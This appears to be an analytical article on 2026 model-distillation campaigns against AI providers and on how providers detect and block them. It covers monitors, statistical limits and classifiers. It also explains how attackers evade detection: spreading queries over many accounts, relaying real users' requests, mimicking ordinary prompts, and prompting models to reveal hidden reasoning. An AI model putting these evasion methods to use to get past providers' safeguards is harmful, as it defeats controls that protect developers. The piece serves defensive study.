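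Moonshot's entry also has problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to use it. The agencies also allege that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's report from the same month mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the attempt on Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. The agencies may have had evidence from elsewhere, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

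### What the accused say

According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to say whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation either.

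Chinese officials rejected the agencies' advisory. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations groundless and an attempt to stigmatise China, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

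The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate method, and Anthropic and the agencies agree. But that doesn't answer the more specific accusation that these companies used false accounts to get answers they had no permission to train on. A detailed rebuttal would have to address the accounts and the metadata, which is difficult while the evidence is private.

### How much distillation explains

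A separate dispute is whether these campaigns made much difference to Chinese models. The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. That inference is weak, because knowing how many answers a company collected isn't enough to determine how many it trained on or how good its model would have been without them.

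Interconnects reached a much milder conclusion in February. It attributed DeepSeek's exchanges to a small team, and although Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough output to matter, it did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the laboratories' abilities. In its view, distillation appeals to Chinese laboratories partly because they are short of chips, and buying answers from an American model lets them use someone else's.

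The Interconnects analysis predates the larger figures. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba are about nine times the February total for all three companies. At Interconnects' assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That estimate may be too high, since an exchange can be much shorter, but the argument that the volumes are small no longer applies to every laboratory.

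Anthropic also reports that in its own experiments distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it has an interest in the question and gives no scores to support the claim. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls distillation only part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models. Just Security also concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

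Distillation probably helped, but by very different amounts across companies and skills. To measure how much, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, and only the accused companies have what they need to do that.

### Delay, and the campaigns nobody has found

Where dates are available, the exposure lasted at least two weeks for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi, four weeks at OpenAI, and around three months for Alibaba and Moonshot. A student model can learn from data collected in much less time. At Alibaba's average of about 1.6 million exchanges a day, an attacker would collect 10,000 in nine minutes, as many as the largest training run in Khilar's study used. At DeepSeek's July rate, an attacker would need about 14 hours to collect half a million exchanges, roughly the number needed to produce the 100,000 traces that made a mid-sized model much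 better at coding tasks.

These cases are not a fair sample. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel examples for its September report and says they aren't typical. A campaign that a provider blocks within an hour is unlikely to appear in such a report, so the published delays may be longer than is usual for campaigns that providers detect.

Undetected campaigns probably bias the figures in the other direction. Anthropic lists huge volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow range of subjects as signs of an attack, and a campaign without them is harder to detect. A developer who needs only a thousand well-chosen answers could collect them from one ordinary account. Campaigns from China may also be easier to detect than others, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there and laboratories need false identities and proxies, which leave traces. An American or European company can open an account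 under its own name and look like any other customer. SenseTime, another of the seven laboratories, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such a buyer may have no extraction accounts of its own to find.

Missing cases can distort an average badly. Suppose a provider catches six of ten campaigns after 30 days each, while the other four run unnoticed for 180 days. The provider would calculate an average exposure of 30 days, when the true average is 90. If it then found the other four as well, its published average would triple even though its detection had improved.

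## How does detection work, and what limits its speed?

To detect extraction, a provider compares incoming queries with those ordinary customers send. It can do this for one account, for a stretch of traffic from many accounts, or for a group of accounts that send similar queries. Each of these tests needs multiple queries, and the number it needs sets a lower limit on T_detect.

### Testing one account at a time

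PRADA, from 2019, is the standard example of a test on a single account. It stores every query a customer sends and measures how far each new query xᵢ is from the nearest earlier one:

dᵢ = min ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, over all earlier queries xⱼ.

Yao, Li and colleagues explain in *FDINET* (2023) that PRADA assumes the distances between an honest customer's queries follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and those between an attacker's do not. This assumption suits one kind of attack on image classifiers, in which the attacker slightly alters a few real images to find where the classifier's answer changes. Many of the altered images then lie at nearly the same short distance from an earlier one.

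PRADA needs many queries because it checks whether a whole collection of distances follows a bell curve. Ten distances fit almost any curve, so the provider has to answer far more queries than that before the test is informative. An attacker can also split the queries across accounts. If a test needs n queries from an account before it can raise an alarm, an attacker with K accounts can collect K × (n − 1) answers without triggering it. With n = 1,000 and 100 accounts, that is 99,900 answers.

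Later designs need fewer queries. FDINET, also for image classifiers, measures how far a query's features (the model's internal description of an image) lie from those of typical training images. In a test on traffic signs, it raised an alarm after 50 queries. But an attacker with 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic reported in February 2026, could send 49 queries from each and collect almost 1.2 million answers. To detect such coordinated attacks, Yao and colleagues added a second test that looks for accounts whose queries deviate in similar ways. It identified cooperating accounts with more than 91% accuracy.

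*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of attackers dividing their queries among accounts by keeping no query history. Its detector hides part of each image, has a neural network rebuild it, and treats a badly rebuilt image as suspicious. The provider doesn't have to wait for more queries, but the method works only if a hostile image looks odd by itself.

Text queries used for extraction usually look ordinary. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied PRADA's original procedure to text, it flagged 49.0% of the attackers' query streams and 51.6% of the legitimate ones, so its alarms did not help distinguish attackers from legitimate users. SEAT, a 2021 detector that looks for suspiciously similar pairs of queries, did little better, flagging 15.0% of attackers' streams and 14.3% of legitimate ones.

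### Testing a window of traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector tests a window of traffic, meaning a batch of consecutive queries from one account or many. A language model first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places queries with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares the window's embeddings with those of past legitimate queries, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For m queries x in the window and n past queries y,

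MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out pairs of a query with itself. The function k measures similarity. It is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The formula adds the average similarity within the window to the average similarity within past traffic, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. Suppose past queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. If the window contains the same mix of subjects, all three averages are 0.3 and the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If the window's queries are more similar to one another (0.6) and less similar to past traffic (0.2), the result is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.5.

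The score of a new window is its average MMD² against 20 legitimate batches. The provider can set the threshold for suspicion without examples of attacks, by comparing pairs of legitimate batches and taking the 95th percentile of their scores.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested a detector on fourteen pairings of attack queries with legitimate ones, in windows of 1,500 queries. It flagged 0.3% of windows of legitimate queries and every window of only attack queries. It also flagged 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59.0% of those in which 5% were.

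A small share of hostile queries is hard to detect because the signal shrinks with the square of that share. If a fraction ρ of the queries in a window is hostile, the expected MMD² is ρ² times that of a purely hostile window, so at 5% it is 1/400 as large. Random noise in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the window size. If an attacker halves the hostile share, the provider therefore needs a window four times as large, and the attacker gets twice as many answers before it fills.

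Window size strongly affects detection. On five of the pairings, the detector caught 74.4% of windows with 5% hostile queries when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when it held 100. A provider can also catch more by lowering the threshold. Moving it to the 90th percentile raised the detection rate for 1,500-query windows from 74.4% to 83.6%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from zero to 1.6% of windows.

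How long a window takes to fill depends on how the attacker spreads queries across accounts. One account that sends 50,000 queries a day fills a 1,500-query window in 43 minutes. If the attacker divides the same traffic evenly among 1,000 accounts, each account takes 30 days to fill its window.

The provider could instead pool all its traffic, but then legitimate queries would dilute the hostile ones. Suppose it answers 100 million queries a day and 50,000 of them, or 0.05%, are hostile. That share is a hundredth of 5%, so the provider would need a window 10,000 times as large, or 15 million queries, to get a comparable result. It would receive that many in under four hours.

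The calculation assumes, however, that legitimate customers always ask about the same things. In practice their questions change, and a larger window removes random noise but not these changes. With 15 million queries, the test would be sensitive enough to react to an exam season or a news event.

Khilar ran into this problem with real chat logs. Over 24 weeks, the MMD test gave false alarms in 11.6% of periods without a campaign, although its threshold was meant to give them in 1%. A provider running one test a week would have a false alarm about every nine weeks instead of every hundred. The two studies' results probably differ because Liu, Guo and Dong calibrated and tested on separate parts of each set of legitimate queries, while Khilar calibrated on past weeks and tested on later ones, as a provider would have to.

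The test also depends on past traffic being free of attack queries. When Liu, Guo and Dong replaced 5% of the past queries with attack queries, the detector flagged 62.7% of legitimate windows. It flagged only 0.3% of windows in which 5% of the queries were attack queries, because those windows now matched the past traffic. Some of the 2026 campaigns ran for months, so providers' records of normal use presumably contain some of their queries.

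### Finding accounts that move together

An attacker who spreads a campaign over many accounts still has to ask about whatever the student needs to learn, so the accounts' questions lean towards the same subjects. Khilar's monitor looks for this shared lean in one week of traffic at a time:

1. It converts every question into an embedding and summarises each account's questions as a fingerprint, which reflects the account's subjects and how closely its questions cluster.
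2. It compares the fingerprint with the traffic of the four previous weeks and keeps only the difference, y.
3. It searches for the group of accounts whose differences agree most.
4. It scores the group by how far its questions concentrate on a broad subject without being near-copies of one another, and raises an alarm if the score is higher than in almost all past weeks.

In Khilar's simulated campaign, each of the 50 accounts sent only about 33 questions a week, so no single account stood out. But 50 accounts form 1,225 pairs, and slight agreement within each pair adds up to a strong signal.

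The first version of the third step gave more weight to accounts with large differences. A chemistry student who asked about nothing else could then outweigh fifty attacker accounts that had mixed ordinary prompts into their traffic. A later version, called hollowed selection, compares only the direction of each difference. For two accounts a and b it calculates

R_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ ‖y_b‖),

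and it sets the comparison of an account with itself to zero. Ordinary prompts make an attacker's difference smaller but barely change its direction, so the accounts still agree.

Khilar took the traffic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised internet address as an account. Khilar then inserted campaigns into 24 weeks of this traffic and counted a detection only if a test raised an alarm with the campaign present but not without it. This allows a direct comparison of the three kinds of test, using the first version of the group test.

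| Campaign inserted | Group test | Window test (MMD) | Per-account test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics questions | 93% | 60% | 1% or less |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Broad mix of generated instructions | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Random prompts from real users | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

The tests detected campaigns on a narrow subject but missed those that covered as many subjects as ordinary traffic. A laboratory that wants a model with general skills may well run a broad campaign.

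Khilar had adjusted the monitor while looking at these 24 weeks, which tends to make results look better than they are. So Khilar stopped changing the design, wrote down 13 predictions, and then ran the monitor once on 17 later weeks that had not influenced any decision. It caught campaigns that drew on a mathematics dataset in 86% to 100% of weeks, depending on the version, with false alarms in about 2% of periods. Hollowed selection caught 50% to 96% of campaigns in which half the prompts were ordinary, while the first version caught none.

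The attacker held a far larger share of the accounts in these tests than it would on a big commercial service, where 50 accounts out of 100,000 would be 0.05%. When attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

In the larger populations, the attacker's accounts still exceeded the alarm threshold when Khilar scored them directly, even when they made up only 0.5% of 10,000 accounts. The monitor missed them because it picked the wrong group to score. A version that examined up to 20 candidate groups often found the right one, but its false-alarm rate was about 5% at best in populations of 5,000 or more. Better search methods might therefore help at a realistic scale, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

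### Why the most coordinated customers set the limit

A monitor that looks for coordinated accounts will always find some, because ordinary customers coordinate too. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. To avoid flagging these groups every week, the provider has to set its alarm threshold above nearly all of them. An extraction campaign is then visible only if it stands out more than that week's most distinctive legitimate group. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

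Legitimate users who share an interest can keep a detector from catching attacks. In a simulation with image queries, Khilar gave some groups of ten legitimate users a shared interest. These groups scored 83 to 159 on a measure of concentration, while the attacks scored 26 to 30. Among 100 accounts, one such group per period reduced the detection rate from 100% to zero.

The monitor detects a coordinated change of subject, whatever the reason for it, so legitimate groups can also trigger an alarm. For example, customers often run a standard set of test questions through a model before they buy access or change versions. When Khilar had three or ten legitimate accounts work through the GSM8K mathematics problems, the first version of the group test raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for real distillation.

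If a legitimate group behaves exactly like a campaign, no better algorithm can help. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of ordinary weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks. The test can't tell the campaign from the group, so it raises an alarm equally often for both. The group alone then causes false alarms in π × (detection rate) of all weeks. This can't exceed α, so

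detection rate ≤ α / π.

With α = 1% and a look-alike group in one week out of ten, the provider can catch at most 10% of campaigns. If such a group appears every week, the provider can catch at most 1%, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

The barrier varies with a provider's customers and over time. Khilar compared how strongly accounts agreed with how strongly they would have agreed if their questions had been assigned to accounts at random. The ratio was 1.14 in the first set of weeks and 2.22 in the later set, both from the same public collection. No provider has published this ratio for its commercial traffic, so outsiders can't say how well a group test would work there.

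### How long a careful provider has to wait

Combining evidence over time can reveal a campaign that is only slightly unusual. Suppose the monitor produces one score a week, and the provider knows how probable each score is with a campaign (p₁) and without one (p₀). Each week, the provider calculates p₁/p₀ for the observed score and multiplies it by the ratios from previous weeks.

Without a campaign, the expected value of this running product stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/a is at most a. A provider that raises the alarm at 1/a therefore keeps the probability of ever having a false alarm at or below a. With a campaign, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of D a week, where D is the expected value of ln(p₁/p₀). Statisticians call D the relative entropy, and it measures how far campaign traffic differs from legitimate traffic. The logarithm has to reach ln(1/a),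 so

expected delay ≈ ln(1/a) / D weeks.

For a = 0.01, ln(1/a) is about 4.6, so the provider waits about 9 weeks if D = 0.5 and about 46 weeks if D = 0.1. The table covers other tolerances.

| Tolerated chance of ever having a false alarm | D = 0.5 | D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 1% | 9.2 weeks | 46 weeks |
| 0.1% | 13.8 weeks | 69 weeks |

In this formula, the provider's wait is affected much more by the attacker's similarity to legitimate traffic than by the provider's caution about false alarms. A provider that wants a hundred times fewer false alarms waits three times as long, while an attacker who reduces D to just a fifth makes the provider wait five times as long. At the pace of Khilar's simulated campaign, the attacker would collect about 15,000 answers in 9.2 weeks and 75,000 in 46 weeks.

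This is close to the best average any test can achieve with these scores, but it assumes that weekly scores are independent and that the provider knows both probabilities. A real provider doesn't know what the campaign looks like, so it has to rank each week's score against those of past weeks. A short history limits the evidence one week can add. With the 320 past periods in Khilar's example, a single week can add at most about 2.24 to the logarithm, so even a blatant campaign takes three weeks to reach 4.6. Daily tests could catch blatant campaigns sooner if the provider can calibrate them, but evidence of a subtle campaign wouldn't build up any faster.

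Slowing down doesn't necessarily help the attacker. If each hostile query adds the same small amount of evidence, d, then halving the number of queries per week halves D and doubles the time before the alarm, so the attacker gets ln(1/a)/d answers either way.

That number can be very small if the provider knows which accounts to watch. About 1.5% of ordinary WildChat prompts concern the kind of mathematics in Khilar's experiments. Khilar calculates that an account sending 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks would include roughly 290 such questions by chance, and that an attacker could add only about 51 more without an ideal monitor noticing. But a provider that already knew which accounts to watch would hardly need the monitor, and most of the delay comes from searching for those accounts among all the others.

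### Relays

A relay like Moonshot's, which forwards real customers' requests to a provider's model, is even harder to detect. Its accounts each sent only about six requests per day, all from people who wanted answers, so the relay did not have to invent any questions.

If the traffic in each relay account looks exactly like an ordinary customer's, D is zero and the expected delay is infinite. The limit α / π gives the same result, because such customers are present every week. In that case, no test on queries alone can distinguish the relay from the people whose requests it forwards.

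Real relays may not be that well hidden. Khilar did not simulate one, and calls this the study's most important missing experiment. A relay might mix many people's conversations in one account, or forward only the requests most useful for training, and a monitor could in principle notice either. But a legitimate company whose app runs on the provider's model also sends many people's conversations through one account, and the provider may not be able to tell from the requests which intermediary has permission.

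### A limit from cryptography

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asks whether any defence that watches only queries could come with a mathematical guarantee. Such a defence must let legitimate customers use the model freely (completeness) and stop attackers before they can reconstruct it (soundness). Karchmer proves that for some models no efficient defence of this kind can do both.

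The proof builds on an algorithm from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), designed for a scientist who has to run experiments in public without revealing their purpose. The learner disguises each query as a random input and keeps a secret key that makes the answers useful. An observer without the key cannot distinguish the learner from someone sending random inputs, so a provider that accepts customers who send random inputs has to accept the attacker as well.

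The result rests on several assumptions:

- The defence is efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- The model is equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size, which is a flow chart of simple tests on the input.
- The problem of learning parity with noise is very hard. In this problem, someone has to recover a secret string of bits from many sums of its bits, each only odd or even, when some of the sums are wrong. Cryptographers generally believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

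Karchmer's theorem covers models such as small decision trees, queried with random strings of bits. A chatbot provider could refuse such meaningless input without losing many customers, so the theorem doesn't show that detection must fail for language models. It does rule out a general proof that watching queries is enough, because such a proof would also have to cover the models for which Karchmer showed it is not enough. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) extends the same approach to learning from quantum data.

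Attackers on language models seldom need cryptography to make their queries look normal. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, MMD and SEAT both detected an attack that generated its own questions from templates and follow-ups. When the attacker instead took questions from a fixed pool of existing user prompts and test problems, the traffic was largely indistinguishable from normal use to both detectors. The student model trained on the fixed pool also did slightly better, averaging 61.1% on the six ability tests, compared with 59.1% for the one trained on generated questions.

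### What hiding costs the attacker

The strongest argument for detection despite these limits is that an attacker who avoids it often learns less. With 3,000 undisguised queries, an attacker could raise the mathematics score of Khilar's small student model by 10.4 percentage points. Campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by at most 4.4 points, or 42% as much, and the one that most closely resembled ordinary traffic raised it by 2.2 points.

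These attackers ran short of questions that were both useful for training and typical of real users. The most successful hidden campaign had the equivalent of only 151 different questions. Liu, Guo and Dong found a similar trade-off when they chose queries to resemble legitimate traffic. At a hostile share of 5%, the detection rate fell from 84% of windows to between 70% and 78%, but the student's accuracy at judging film reviews also fell, from 76% to 67%.

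The 42% figure is unlikely to be a general limit. It depends on a small test, in which the best hidden campaign added only about 18 problems to those the student could solve. The attacker's questions came from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which imitated real users badly, and a current model would probably imitate them much better. A relay has plenty of realistic questions. Hiding also caused no measurable loss with Khilar's second student, which already had the skill.

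Providers can respond more dependably by also using payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests. If the queries in a campaign give D = 0.1 per week and this metadata adds an independent 0.9, the expected delay at a = 0.01 falls from 46 weeks to less than five. Some of this evidence, such as a payment card shared by many accounts, is available before the first query.

Combining queries with metadata also improves detection. Khilar assumed that a provider had already linked 30% of a campaign's accounts through metadata, then added the accounts whose queries most closely matched theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where the monitor had performed poorly by itself. The test was easier than real detection, because it used the campaign's true size and thresholds that a real provider couldn't have set in advance. Even so,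 it suggests that a group test is more useful for completing an investigation than for starting one.

A provider can also create evidence instead of waiting for it. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group in randomly chosen weeks and watching whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work. But detection took twelve weeks, and a legitimate team that shared its work between accounts was also flagged in 82% to 98% of runs.

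## Can detection be fast enough to act as prevention?

Detection prevents a loss whenever the provider recognizes an extraction attempt before it sends the answer. The tests described so far are too slow because they need many queries, which the provider answers in the meantime. But a single request sometimes reveals an extraction attempt, and a provider that refuses it loses nothing on that request, even if it never learns who sent it.

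### Before, during and after the answer

A check on the request can finish before the model writes anything. A check on the output can run while the model is writing, as long as the provider holds the text back until it passes the check. OpenAI added an output check after the July campaign, and Tom's Hardware reports that it detects and holds streamed output that might expose hidden reasoning.

A check that runs after the answer has gone out can protect only later answers. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes such a check for misuse in general, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. On the model Claude Fable 5, the check flags 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier finds, but it doesn't block any of them.

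If query-time blocking stops a share c of the attacker's requests, the amount taken becomes

N = r × (1 − c) × T × u.

The earlier ten-day campaign, with 50,000 answers a day and 80% of them useful, shows how blocking compares with a fast ban.

| Defence | Useful answers taken in ten days |
|---|---|
| None | 400,000 |
| Blocking 90% of requests | 40,000 |
| Ban after two hours, attacker never returns | 3,300 |
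| Ban after two hours, attacker returns six hours later each time | 100,000 |
| Ban after two hours, attacker has spare accounts ready | 400,000 |

A fast ban is the best of these defences if it stops the attacker permanently, but worthless if they can switch accounts immediately. Just Security estimates that replacing banned accounts takes hours, which would put a real attacker near the fourth row. But Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and an attacker with that many spares is closer to the last row. Blocking doesn't have this weakness, because requests from a new account go through the same check.

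### What a single request can give away

An attacker who wants hidden reasoning usually has to ask for it. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the internal reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. The operators in OpenAI's July case asked a model to decrypt a trace and copy it out. The wording of both requests shows their purpose, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. In its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, counts reasoning extraction among the most urgent methods.

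Unlike a request for hidden reasoning, a request to fix a bug or summarise a contract doesn't reveal an attempt at extraction, yet the answer is still useful for training. A faster classifier wouldn't help, because the request itself contains no evidence of extraction. The provider can detect extraction of ordinary answers only from a pattern across many queries, which takes time to emerge. Query-time blocking therefore protects hidden reasoning much better than it protects the model's other output.

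Even for reasoning, the boundary between legitimate use and distillation is not always clear. A student who wants a proof explained and a distiller may ask for every step in almost the same words. The provider also has to check every request from every customer, so the check must be accurate and use little compute.

One solution is to use two classifiers in sequence. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such a system for blocking harmful requests. A lightweight probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The system adds about 1% to computing costs.

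Suppose the first stage flags 5% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those. The provider then refuses only 0.05% of legitimate requests and runs the compute-intensive classifier on a small part of its traffic. But an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the two together catch about 90%.

### Anthropic's October measures

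Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, is the fullest public account of query-time blocking against extraction. It says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

Anthropic restricted how customers' software can move or replay reasoning, which is a form of output limiting. It also used a two-stage classifier to block requests that try to extract the reasoning, and punished persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that internal and external teams attacked the classifiers, and that Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic considers the system about as robust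 as its safeguards against helping to build bioweapons.

It is hard to say how much of the reduction is due to the classifier. If Anthropic closed a replay route that attackers had relied on, the attackers would have collected far less data even without the classifier.

The measure also covers only part of what an attacker can take. It counts reasoning on Anthropic's own platform, and KultureGeek points out that the attackers may have gone to other providers. It leaves out ordinary answers, which an attacker can still collect and train on. If a new technique gets past both the classifier and the investigators, the total will omit the tokens it yields, and the reduction will look larger than it is.

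The figure also doesn't show how much worse the attackers' models will be. Khilar's results for a small student suggested that the gain grows roughly as N^0.33. On that curve, taking 90% less data lowers the gain by 53%, and taking 99% less lowers it by 78%. That would still be a serious setback, but the curve comes from one small model learning school mathematics, and these attackers may already have many traces from earlier campaigns.

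Anthropic had also not yet faced a highly persistent attack on the new measures. Results from the first weeks after a change are probably the most favourable, since attackers have had little time to adapt.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a more direct test of adaptation. Automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt, adjusting their methods as they went. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the tests, and a company's own automated attackers may be less inventive than a rival laboratory's staff. Still, the result suggests that a determined provider can make this kind of extraction rare.

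### What an attacker can take in two hours

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) quotes the company as saying it does this "often in less than two hours" after an account starts a campaign. KultureGeek reports that the bans "sometimes" come within two hours of the start of an operation. It matters a great deal whether the two hours are measured from the start of the account's activity or the start of the campaign.

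The Alibaba campaign predates these measures but can serve as an illustration. Its 151 million exchanges over about 90 days average roughly 70,000 an hour. If the whole network had run at that rate from the start and Anthropic had shut all of it down after two hours, Alibaba would have collected about 140,000 exchanges.

Those 140,000 exchanges are a small fraction of 151 million, but enough to train on. If each recorded task took at least five exchanges, as in the traces that Raoof and colleagues used, they would make at most 28,000 traces. Raoof and colleagues' student model got nearly three-quarters of its improvement on command-line tasks from about 31,600 traces.

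Now suppose the two hours apply to each account separately. With 5,000 accounts in use at a time, each would send about 14 requests an hour and lose access after about 28 requests. Collecting 151 million exchanges would then take about 5.4 million accounts. If new accounts took money or effort to obtain, cutting off each one this quickly would have made the campaign impractical, even if Anthropic never stopped it as a whole.

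An attacker could respond to fast bans by sending far more queries from each account before it is banned. But a new account that immediately runs at its limit is conspicuous, and the advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching for this. The attacker therefore has to choose between accounts that are productive for a short time and accounts that last longer but yield little.

"Often" is also consistent with some accounts lasting much longer. If Anthropic bans nine of ten accounts after two hours and the tenth after 30 days, the average account lasts about three days. If all ten were used at the same rate, nearly all the exchanges would come from the tenth. To show how fast its detection is, a provider should therefore publish the share of exchanges that attackers collected before the ban, as well as the typical time to a ban.

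*Inference-Layer Security (2026)* simulates attacks on AI services and assumes a much longer delay, with a median of about 90 days to identify a distillation account. Its simulated accounts start out behaving like casual users, and later behave so much like keen legitimate users that the provider has to study weeks of history to tell them apart. The 90-day figure wasn't measured, but it is reasonable for a patient attacker extracting ordinary answers. Two hours is more plausible when accounts keep asking for hidden reasoning.

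### From a few accounts to the whole network

After blocking a request, a provider still has to decide what to do about the account. Banning it after one blocked request would be rash, because even a very accurate classifier will eventually block a request from a legitimate customer who sends many. A series of blocked requests is much better evidence of extraction.

Banning accounts one at a time may achieve little. In the *Inference-Layer Security* simulation, sophisticated campaigns respond to bans by moving the lost work to their surviving accounts, each of which can triple its activity. Such a campaign could lose two-thirds of its accounts without slowing down. The provider therefore needs to find most of a campaign's accounts quickly, before banning any.

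Khilar proposes using timing to find the remaining accounts. An attacker's software has to decide which account sends each request, and its method of choosing leaves a pattern in when requests start and answers end. The provider can measure this pattern without reading the conversations.

One useful measure compares how much a group's total activity varies with how much each account's activity varies. If Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress, the occupancy ratio is

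R = Var(ΣXᵢ) / ΣVar(Xᵢ).

Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program sends a new request as soon as its last one finishes. Each account is busy 20% of the time, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. If the accounts belonged to unrelated people, the number of busy accounts would also have a variance of 6.4, so R would be 1. But because the eight programs never pause, exactly eight accounts are always busy, so the variance of that number is 0 and R is 0. Real programs pause between requests, so their R is between 0 and 1.

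Khilar tested several such measures on a live system with 742 accounts and on records of real traffic with up to 3,069 accounts. The tests started with a fifth of a campaign's accounts already identified. For several common ways of dividing requests among accounts, ranking the remaining accounts by timing gave an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one.

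Twenty minutes would be well within a two-hour limit, but the ranking alone doesn't justify a ban. At a score of 0.92, an average campaign account still ranks below 8% of unrelated ones, which would be 80,000 accounts on a service with a million. Legitimate companies also spread work over several accounts, and Khilar found that their timing looks the same, so timing can show that accounts share software but not what the software is for.

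The attacker can avoid leaving the pattern by giving each program its own account. If the provider's usage limits are loose, this doesn't reduce the attacker's throughput. If the limits are tight and the attacker can run few requests at once, throughput falls to 55% to 61% of the original. Tight usage limits therefore make this form of detection harder to evade.

### Slowing, charging and warning

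A provider that isn't sure enough to ban a suspicious group can slow it down and check whether traffic rises on other accounts. The randomised throttling that Khilar proposed for query monitoring makes this an experiment. Suppose the provider slows the group in six weeks out of twelve, chosen at random. There are 924 ways to choose the six weeks. If the group's work isn't moving to other accounts, the probability that the chosen weeks match a rise in traffic elsewhere better than all 923 alternatives is 1 in 924, or about 0.1%.

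The calculation doesn't depend on past traffic, so attackers can't skew the provider's lottery by gradually changing what looks normal. They can do this to a detector that bases its thresholds on past traffic. When Khilar's simulated campaign grew slowly through the weeks that the monitor used to set its thresholds, the most robust detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%.

The experiment still flags most legitimate teams that use automatic failover, software that switches to another account when one slows down or stops responding. Twelve weeks is also far too long to prevent much extraction.

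Khilar's later timing study applies the same idea to single requests. The provider secretly picks about half of its answers at random and delays the end of each by a fraction of a second. If a program waits for an answer before sending its next request from another account, that request will also be late, but only when the answer was delayed. A busy network would provide thousands of these trials a day. But a company that shares one queue of work between its own accounts would show the same link, so the provider still has to find out who runs the software.

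Charging for blocked requests puts a price on repeated attempts, which are otherwise free. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, an attacker needs an average of 1/q attempts per success. If we treat OpenAI's success rates as values of q, that average would be about two attempts before the changes and 500 after them. At a price p per attempt, each success would cost an average of p/q, so even a small charge adds up when the classifier lets few attempts through.

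The calculation assumes every attempt is independent. But an attacker who finds a phrasing that works will reuse it, as the laboratory that tested 12,000 techniques on Claude did. The charge then applies mainly to the attempts made while searching for that phrasing. KultureGeek dates Anthropic's policy to 24 September and reports that it covers only filters with a stated error rate below 0.1%, although an innocent customer may still pay when a filter makes a mistake.

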